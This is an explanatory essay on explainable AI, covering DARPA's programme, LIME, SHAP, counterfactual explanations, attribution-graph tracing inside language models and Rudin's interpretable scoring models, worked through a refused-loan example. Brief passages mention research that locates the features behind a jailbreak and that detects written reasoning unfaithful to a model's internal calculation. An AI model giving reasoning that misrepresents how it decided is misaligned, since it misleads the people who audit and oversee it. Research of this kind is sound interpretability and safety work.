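# Explainable AI and safety: explanations after the fact compared with records made at runtime

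## What explainable AI is for, and four ways to explain a decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research and practice of making an AI system's decisions understandable to the engineers who build it, the staff who use it, the officials who supervise it and the people its decisions affect. The need is greatest where a wrong decision does serious harm, as with a diagnosis, a court's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, or a bank's refusal of credit. Researchers infer explanations from outside a model after it has produced its answer, build models that supply their own explanations, or record what a system does as it runs, though this last approach is less often called explainable AI.

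### Why learned models are opaque

Early AI programs had a milder version of the problem. Programmers wrote the rules by hand, in symbols that a person could roughly read, and the program could print a trace of the steps behind its conclusion. This history appears in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that launched the US Defense Department research agency's programme on the subject. The hand-built systems cost too much and could not handle the complexity of the real world, and the machine-learning techniques that overtook them build models "in their own internal representations". Even the old traces had disappointed their users. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, points out that a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough to explain it.

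A learned model, unlike a set of hand-written rules, is built from examples. Developers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it examples with known answers. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit those answers. Nobody writes a rule about income or debt. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of parameters. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, and a single parameter seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Even experts often cannot make sense of the combination, according to *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

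A system can be opaque in this sense even when nothing about it is secret. The developer of a neural network can print every parameter, and every intermediate value for a given input, and still not understand the network's decision. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give an extreme example in which a program on a deterministic computer dumps the contents of its memory at every instruction. Any such program could do this, and the record would be complete, but nobody could use it for any but the most trivial problems.

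### What the field set out to do

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) describes a research programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems and one studied the psychology of explanation. The intended user was someone who depends on a system's output and has to decide what to do with it, such as an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate, or a test operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Explanations were meant to let these users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their systems. An earlier programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), lists six questions a user might ask about a system. Two are about a single decision, namely why the system made it and why it did not choose differently. Explaining one decision does not answer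 the other four, which are about how the system behaves in general (where it does well, where it goes wrong, when to rely on it and how to correct a mistake).

In its 2016 call, DARPA also ranked three things an explanation might achieve. The lowest was explaining individual decisions, the next was conveying a model's overall strengths and weaknesses, and the highest was enabling the user to identify and correct mistakes, which DARPA thought was beyond most machine learning of the time. DARPA also assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha's article illustrates this tension with a graph, but they call the graph "notional", meaning that it doesn't plot measured data.

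While DARPA was asking for explanations, two academic papers examined why people wanted them. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) traced the demand to a mismatch. Training rewards a model for accurate predictions on test data, but the people who deploy it also care about things they cannot easily score, such as whether a hiring decision is legal and ethical. Lipton found that researchers wanted interpretability for trust, clues about causes, good performance in unfamiliar conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the others. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good enough test score supplies it and no explanation is needed. If trust means feeling at ease, an explanation might produce that feeling without improving anyone's judgement.

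Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They argue that the need for it comes from what they call incompleteness, which means that the people who specify a problem cannot write down everything that matters to them. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or encode in advance every kind of unfairness a loan model might pick up, and an explanation is one way to reveal such gaps. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where mistakes have minor consequences or where long use has already shown that a system can be trusted, as with machines that sort mail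 by postal code. It seems right to judge the need for explanation by what testing cannot cover, but an explanation helps only if it describes the system accurately, and a gap in the specification does not guarantee that.

Researchers often use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, as Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) note in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*. They had to correct their own chapter after publication because it gave Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability. Confusion over methods does more damage than confusion over terms. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, review papers have "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing a model that a person can read in the first place.

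### A refused loan and five aims

An invented example helps show the differences. A lender's model gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1, based on whether their income is low and whether they have recently defaulted on a debt. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.50.

| Low income | Recent default | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Accept |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | Accept |
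| No | Yes | 0.40 | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | Refuse |

Our applicant has a low income and a recent default, scores 0.90 and is refused. Neither fact alone would have been enough for a refusal. On its own, low income adds 0.20 to the starting score of 0.10, and a default adds 0.30. Adding both to the starting score gives only 0.60, so the remaining 0.30 appears only when the two facts occur together. The whole model fits in four rows, so anyone can check an explanation against it, but a model that used thirty yes-or-no facts would need more than a billion rows.

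The goals that DARPA, Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim set out overlap a good deal. For high-stakes decisions, they reduce to five: predicting the system's behaviour, finding its faults, letting an affected person contest a decision, reconstructing what happened, and intervening in time. Different people have different aims. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA's programme, Turek says that developers want fine detail so that they can modify the system, end users want help with a decision, and regulators want to know that the pattern of decisions is defensible. The list of five omits trust because trust is only useful when it matches what the system can do, and tests of prediction and fault-finding measure that more directly.

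Prediction has an established test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. The experimenter gives a person an explanation and a new input, then asks what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. A loan officer who hears only that the default led to our applicant's refusal would probably expect the model to refuse a well-paid applicant with a default, but the model accepts that applicant, at 0.40.

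An experimenter can test whether explanations help people find faults by planting a fault, or choosing a known one, and counting how often reviewers catch it with and without the explanation. DARPA's evaluations included a similar comparison. Gunning and Aha list trials with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that cannot produce them. Where the fault lies also matters. The jump to 0.90 might reflect a few odd cases in the lender's past loans, which is a fault in the model. Or a data supplier might be marking repaid debts as defaults. The model is then working as designed on false information, and studying the model alone will not expose the error.

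An explanation must do more than inform people if they are to contest a decision. Lipton requires clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and a natural way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. A black box does not break down into parts that an appellant could dispute. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, connects this objection with criticism of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The applicant must be able to identify a claim that would change the outcome if it proved false, and correcting it must actually change the outcome. Suppose the default belongs to someone with the same name. Once the lender removes it, the score drops to 0.30 and the loan is approved. Laws that give people a right to an explanation are meant to allow something like this.

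Reconstruction is usually the job of someone who was not there, such as an auditor, a court or an accident investigator. The OECD site's post calls the ability to do this "traceability" and lists it separately from transparency about a system's internal workings. A fair test is whether two outsiders, working independently and using only the surviving evidence, can each establish what the system received, which version was running, what it produced and who acted on the result, and whether their accounts agree.

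An explanation meant to support intervention succeeds if a person with the power to stop or change the action learns enough from it to do so before the harm occurs. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that staff at a bedside or in the control room of a plant must grasp an explanation quickly, while someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours. A hospital cannot take back a dose the way a lender can reverse a refusal a week later. The person must also know what to do, and DARPA's proposed measures included asking users to predict how they should intervene.

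Doing these tests properly costs money. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments with real users on the real task, cheaper experiments with lay people on simplified tasks, and formal proxies that involve no people, such as the number of inputs a model uses. They consider a proxy most appropriate for kinds of models that human experiments have already validated. A short formula, for example, may look easy to understand but still mislead the people who rely on it.

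### Four sources of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person, given the input and the parameters, can step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton calls this property simulatability. The lender's four rows easily meet this standard. In a real example, Lipton reports that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, a comparatively simple weighted formula, and cited interpretability as a reason. But he does not call whole families of models interpretable, because a linear formula with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

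A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that works from outside the model after it has decided. The best-known examples, LIME and SHAP, are feature attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation instead states what change in the input would have changed the decision, for example that the lender would have accepted the application without the default. Post-hoc methods are attractive because developers can keep an accurate but opaque model and still explain it. According to Sheh and Monteath, however, such an explanation may match the model in the cases someone has examined but differ from it elsewhere, and generally only further testing will show where.

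Language models add a source that older systems mostly lacked, the model's own written account. It may take the form of written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which the model generates before its answer, or of a rationale that it writes afterwards when somebody asks. An interpretable model and a language model that accounts for itself both give model-produced explanations, but the reader is looking at different things: the calculation itself in one case, and text that may or may not correspond to the calculation in the other. Lipton raised the same doubt about people, whose ways of deciding and of explaining may be separate processes. He also described a game-playing agent whose developers trained a second model, on explanations from human players, to narrate its strategy. However plausible the narration, it might not describe the agent's decisions at all. (Since a separate model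 wrote it, it counts as post-hoc.)

The remaining source is the run log, the stored record of one run: its inputs, the versions of model and software, intermediate steps, actions, outputs and any human interventions. For the refused loan, it would hold the application as the system received it, the version of the model, the score of 0.90, the threshold of 0.50, the refusal, and the name of any officer who reviewed it. Record-keeping was a minor part of DARPA's programme. AFCEA, a US defence-electronics association, described one of the programme's two fields of application as "recording autonomous unmanned system actions", but in its own call the agency emphasised explaining a vehicle's decisions to its operator. In the old rule-based programs, the log and the explanation were nearly the same because each step in the trace was a readable rule, but a learned model has no such rules to record.

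"Runtime transparency" can mean a live display for an operator, an archive for auditors, or a view into the model's calculation as it happens. Lipton's use of "transparency" to mean an understanding of how a model works adds to the confusion. For comparing records with explanations, it is useful to define runtime transparency more narrowly, as making visible what a system received, did and wrote while it was running. The run log is the record that remains afterwards, and it may not be enough to tell why the system did what it did.

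### What happened, what caused it, and whether it was justified

When our applicant asks why the lender refused, they could be asking any of three questions. One is what happened. On a certain day, a certain version of the model received "low income, recent default" and returned 0.90, and the lender's software issued a refusal. Another is what caused the refusal, which depends on what would have happened under other conditions. Without the default, the score would be 0.30, and without the low income, it would be 0.40. Either change would reverse the decision. The record of our applicant's case contains neither of those scores because neither case occurred. To find them, someone has to know the model or run it again.

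Explanations of what caused an output can be judged on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually caused the output, and completeness is the degree to which it includes every factor that mattered. "The lender refused because of the recent default" is faithful but incomplete, because it omits the applicant's low income. "Because of the default, the low income and the applicant's age" includes both facts but is less faithful, because the model doesn't use age. "Because of the applicant's postcode" is neither faithful nor complete. A good explanation of this refusal would name both the default and the low income, and add that neither was sufficient alone.

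Plausibility is no substitute for either measure. Sheh and Monteath argue that an infinite number of explanations fit any single decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They call this the "one true" explanation, though they allow that people can give it at different levels of abstraction. A reader may be unable to tell it from the rest. Lipton warns that officials in human institutions have credited hiring and college admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, when these explanations often hid discrimination by race or gender. A developer who tunes explanations until users find them satisfying could reproduce this problem, deliberately or not.

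Whether a decision was justified, meaning right to make, is a separate question. (Sheh and Monteath use "justification" differently, for any explanation of a specific decision, good or bad.) Lipton retells a medical case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept them alive. A perfect record of the model's outputs would not have revealed the danger, and a faithful explanation ("asthma lowered the predicted risk") would have revealed it only to a reader who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Similarly, somebody has to look beyond the lender's model to judge whether a low income together with a default should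 count as so much worse than either alone. That depends on how such borrowers repay and on what the law and fairness allow.

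## The case for inferring explanations from outside the model

To learn whether the default caused our applicant's refusal, we have to find out what score the model returns without it. Post-hoc methods do this by running the model again on altered inputs and comparing the outputs. They need little more than a way to submit inputs and read outputs, so the same method works on a four-row table, a neural network with millions of parameters, or a kind of model not yet invented. Researchers call such methods model-agnostic.

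The lender does not have to change its model, so it loses no accuracy. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) list this as an advantage of post-hoc explanations in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, although they go on to argue that people can learn little about complex models from such explanations. If a hospital replaced an accurate model with a readable one that misjudged more patients, the loss of accuracy would harm those patients.

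Someone other than the developer can also produce the explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that companies want to withhold the details of their algorithms to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, and to stop applicants from gaming the system. A regulator with permission to query the lender's model could still test it without seeing its parameters.

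The result also does not depend on what a model writes about itself, because it is measured by comparing the scores with and without the default.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around one case, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. LIME approximates the model's behaviour around that case in four steps.

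1. The user chooses components that a person can understand. For a text these are words, each present or absent. For a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, which the method greys out to make them "absent". The model itself may work from quite different numbers.
2. The method makes thousands of variants of the case by switching off random selections of its components, and runs the model on each variant.
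3. It gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, allowing only a limited number of components, such as ten words. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

Formally, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

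$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the original model and π<sub>x</sub> gives the weights. The first term is the weighted sum of the squared differences between *f* and *g* over all the variants. The second penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

Our applicant's case has only three variants, so we can use them all. Suppose we halve the weight for each fact that changes. The applicant's own case counts 1, the two cases with one problem count ½ each, and the case with neither counts ¼. The best-fitting sum then gives low income a coefficient of 0.40 and the default 0.50, compared with 0.35 and 0.45 under equal weights. The weighted sum predicts a score of about 0.87 for our applicant instead of the true 0.90, because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce the jump when the two problems coincide. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful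 explanation of this kind may not exist if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variants and showing users the result.

The method was practical even on 2016 hardware. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image-recognition network from Google, took around ten minutes.

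To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues used models whose basis for each prediction was already known. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these models used. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but the same test isn't possible on a deep network, because the true basis for its predictions isn't known.

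The LIME paper's experiments with people come closer to the aim of finding faults. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% right on held-out posts. LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have no connection with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a fresh set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data scored 69.0% on those pages but only 88.6% on the original test, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the wrong classifier. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both and usually chose the right one. Other workers improved the bad classifier by marking words for deletion,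 in three rounds that took just under eleven minutes in all.

In another trial, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Anybody could recognise this fault once the snow was highlighted, but a subtler one might not have stood out.

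### SHAP: dividing the credit

The choice of weights affects LIME's answer, as the loan example shows, and Ribeiro and colleagues had no theory that singled out one choice. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, supplied one. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce a starting value plus one number for each input, and asked which numbers would meet three conditions:

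- The starting value and the inputs' shares must add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy).
- An input that is absent must get no credit (missingness).
- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, or as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall (consistency).

Only one set of numbers meets all three. These are the Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's name for applying them to a model's output. The share of input *i* is

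$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *f(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The difference in the square brackets is what input *i* adds to the score when it joins *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value of an input is therefore the average amount it adds when the inputs are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order.

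With two inputs there are only two orders. Take as the reference an applicant with neither problem, who scores 0.10.

| Order | Low income adds | Default adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low income first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Default first | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The shares add up to 0.80, the difference between our applicant's score of 0.90 and the reference score of 0.10. The calculation gives each problem 0.15, half of the extra 0.30 that comes from their combination.

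A Shapley value divides the credit for a result, so a problem's share can differ from the amount by which the score would fall if that problem went away. Subtracting low income's 0.35 from 0.90 leaves 0.55, which would still mean a refusal, but the model gives an applicant with only a default 0.40 and accepts them. Removing either problem alone would reverse the refusal. Anyone who wants to know what would change the result has to run the model on a changed application.

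The shares also depend on the reference. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output instead of its output for one chosen applicant, and average over the data for the inputs not yet in the group. Suppose half of all applicants had a low income, half had a recent default, and the two were unrelated. The average score would be 0.425, and our applicant's shares would be about 0.21 and 0.26. These figures explain why the applicant scored worse than average, while 0.35 and 0.45 explain why they scored worse than an applicant with a clean record. If a lender publishes shares without naming the reference, the explanation is incomplete.

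Each added input doubles the computation needed for the exact calculation, so it soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but replaces its weights with ones derived from the Shapley formula, which make the regression match both the reference score and the actual score exactly. In the loan example, this again gives shares of 0.35 and 0.45. For larger models, it estimates the shares from a sample of groups, usually assuming that the inputs are independent. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than an earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy.

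They also checked the rule against people's intuitions. Thirty online participants considered a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, but 2 if the patient had both, and divided the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. The Shapley value is 1 for each. In this task and another about sharing a prize, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method specific to neural networks. This supports the rule as a way to divide credit, but it does not show whether people can use the shares to catch a mistake in a model they don't already understand.

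### Counterfactual explanations

A person who receives a decision may want to understand it, contest it, or get a better result next time. Wachter and colleagues argue that none of these requires knowing how the model works inside. In their example of a useful explanation, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

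To find such a statement, a program searches for altered data *x′* that would bring the model's output to a chosen target *y′* while staying as close as possible to the person's real data *x*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and *d* measures how far the data have moved. The program starts from random values of *x′* and adjusts them to reduce the total. It then raises λ to increase the penalty for missing the target, and repeats the adjustment until the score is close enough. Different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues think that several are often more helpful than one. Our applicant has two counterfactuals, and each changes only one fact, either the default or the low income.

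Whether the advice makes sense depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small, 941-weight network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They then searched for changes to each student's inputs that would give an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search changed race to meaningless fractions. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4. They solved this by dividing each change by the typical spread of that input in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This measure favours explanations that change only a few inputs. For three of the five students they list, the counterfactual now changed only the exam score.

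The other two students were Black, and their counterfactuals also changed their race to white. This showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race, without anyone having to interpret the 941 weights. But a counterfactual that does not change race does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

Of the methods so far, this one best fits the aim of contesting a decision. Our applicant learns that the lender would have accepted the application without the default, and can challenge the record of the default if it is wrong. The phrase "without opening the black box" in the paper's title means that the applicant doesn't have to understand the inside of the model. However, Wachter and colleagues ran the search with ADAM, an algorithm that developers normally use to train networks, and using it requires knowing how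 the score responds to a tiny change in each input. A developer can calculate that from the parameters, but an auditor who could only submit applications would have to estimate it or search by trial and error.

### Tracing features inside the network

All these methods relate inputs to outputs without examining what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the calculations inside a neural network in terms people can understand. Unlike the other methods, it requires access to the model's parameters and intermediate values. But it leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce its accuracy, and it still doesn't rely on explanations the model generates about itself.

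A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention layers move information between tokens, and other layers, made of artificial neurons, process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so a list of active neurons explains little. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, work around this. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the neurons do using a much larger set of units called features. The training penalises the network for errors and for activating many features at once. Many of the resulting features correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the idea of a US state.

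Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is easier to read but only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study, adding error terms wherever it differs from the original and copying the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may produce them by a different mechanism.

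The researchers use it to draw an attribution graph, a map of how the input led to the output. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and the edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers typically discard about nine-tenths of the nodes, which loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains, and then group features with similar roles by hand.

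In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active. An ordinary log of the run would contain the prompt and the answer but not the intermediate step through Texas.

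The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features dropped, the features for naming a capital changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because changing the intermediate step could not have redirected the answer in this way if that step played no part in producing it.

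Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, and altering them there changed the likely final word. The same change at other tokens had no effect. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the other rhymes or the transcoder had missed the planning. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen later studied rhyme planning under two conditions that could prove the claim false. A feature must predict the word before the model writes it, and must also have a causal effect on that word.

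Although these methods look inside the network, their explanations are still inferences by an observer. Researchers build the graph. They train the transcoder, decide how much to discard, and name and group the features, and a different team might make different choices. Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs hypotheses about the original model, whereas the lender's four rows are the calculation itself. Some of the interventions used to test a graph are bound to agree with it, because the technique holds part of the network fixed at the values that the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to interventions that change the model's actual output.

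### What the tracing methods can do so far

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. This was partly because the early graphs took attention patterns as given, so they showed what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. A later paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, added the missing attention calculations and confirmed some hypotheses that the researchers could not check before.

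Reading the graphs has also begun to take less labour. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues still grouped features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they had tried was good enough. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and had it group them. Their system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts that required two steps to reach a capital city. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of completions to Wikipedia text and used another language model to pick out those worth a person's attention. At that scale a developer could screen many decisions instead of studying a few, though the screening would depend on a second opaque model.

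Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the description of the groups as well. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, they found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give advice it would normally refuse. Adjusting those features changed the behaviour, so the method can find a fault and also point to where a developer might correct it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses the graphs to look for mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal calculation. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators, but each graph explains one feature at one stage of the process, not a whole image.

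Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B both date from 2024, and neither was the largest model of its time. The method's success on them doesn't guarantee that it will work on the much more capable systems of late 2026. Because it explains one output token at a time, it also may not work for a decision that takes a model thousands of tokens to reach.

Tracing is also limited by access to the model. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have replicated and extended the work, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. An open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, lets anyone build graphs and run interventions if the model's parameters are available and someone has already trained transcoders for it. An outside auditor can therefore trace such a model, but if the lender's model is closed, the auditor has to either rely on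 the lender to do the tracing or get permission to query the model and return to LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals.

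## The case for explanations that come from the model itself

Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should be made with models people can read directly, like the lender's four-row table, so that nobody needs a separate method to explain them. Others see promise in language models, which write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

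Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person reading it doesn't know whether their case is one of them.

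A simple model may closely match another model's predictions but calculate them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

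This objection is strongest against methods like LIME, which fit a second model. A counterfactual is true of the original model, because somebody has run that model on the altered application. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest to make. Only the applicant knows whether saving money would be easier than finding a better-paid job, and they may have to try before they know.

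### A point-scoring model

Rudin's alternative can be very small. The following model predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years.

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests reach a second, higher cut-off | +1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking local ordinances | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

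| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A defendant can work out by hand how their predicted risk would change if they were a different age. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%. With the same record, a 30-year-old would score 1 and have a risk of 50.0%, and a 45-year-old would have a risk of 26.9%.

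Doctors and criminologists have written scoring cards like this by hand since at least 1928, but a machine-learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the facts and the points on this one. It looks for the points *b* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{i,j}}\Bigr)+\lambda\sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j\neq 0]$$

Here *x<sub>i,j</sub>* is fact *j* about person *i* in the training data, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if police arrested that person again and −1 if they did not. The first term grows when the model gives a low risk to people who were rearrested or a high risk to people who were not. The second adds λ for every fact on the card, so a fact stays only if it lowers the first term by at least λ. The points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, so each candidate fact multiplies the number of possible cards by 21, which makes the search hard. According to Rudin, RiskSLIM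 can find the best card, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of facts. One of her medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a card by hand.

A short card also leaves less room for mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain an error, assuming the errors are independent. A defendant who wants to contest a score from the card has five lines to check. Anyone who reads the card can also see that it leaves out the current crime. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime either, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it.

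### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin criticizes DARPA's "notional" graph, which showed accuracy falling as explainability rose. She considers this trade-off a myth for structured data, meaning tables with inherently meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. She says simple methods often do about as well as complicated ones on such data.

Some evidence comes from three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. Their rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. This reflects poorly on COMPAS, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that three rules can match the best black box that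 machine learning could produce. Rudin also cites studies that compared standard and interpretable learning methods directly on recidivism and found them about equally accurate.

Rudin's evidence on credit is closer to our lender's case. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Her team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well. In another project, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Performance improved more when the researchers could read the model's results, because they could then notice and correct faults in the data.

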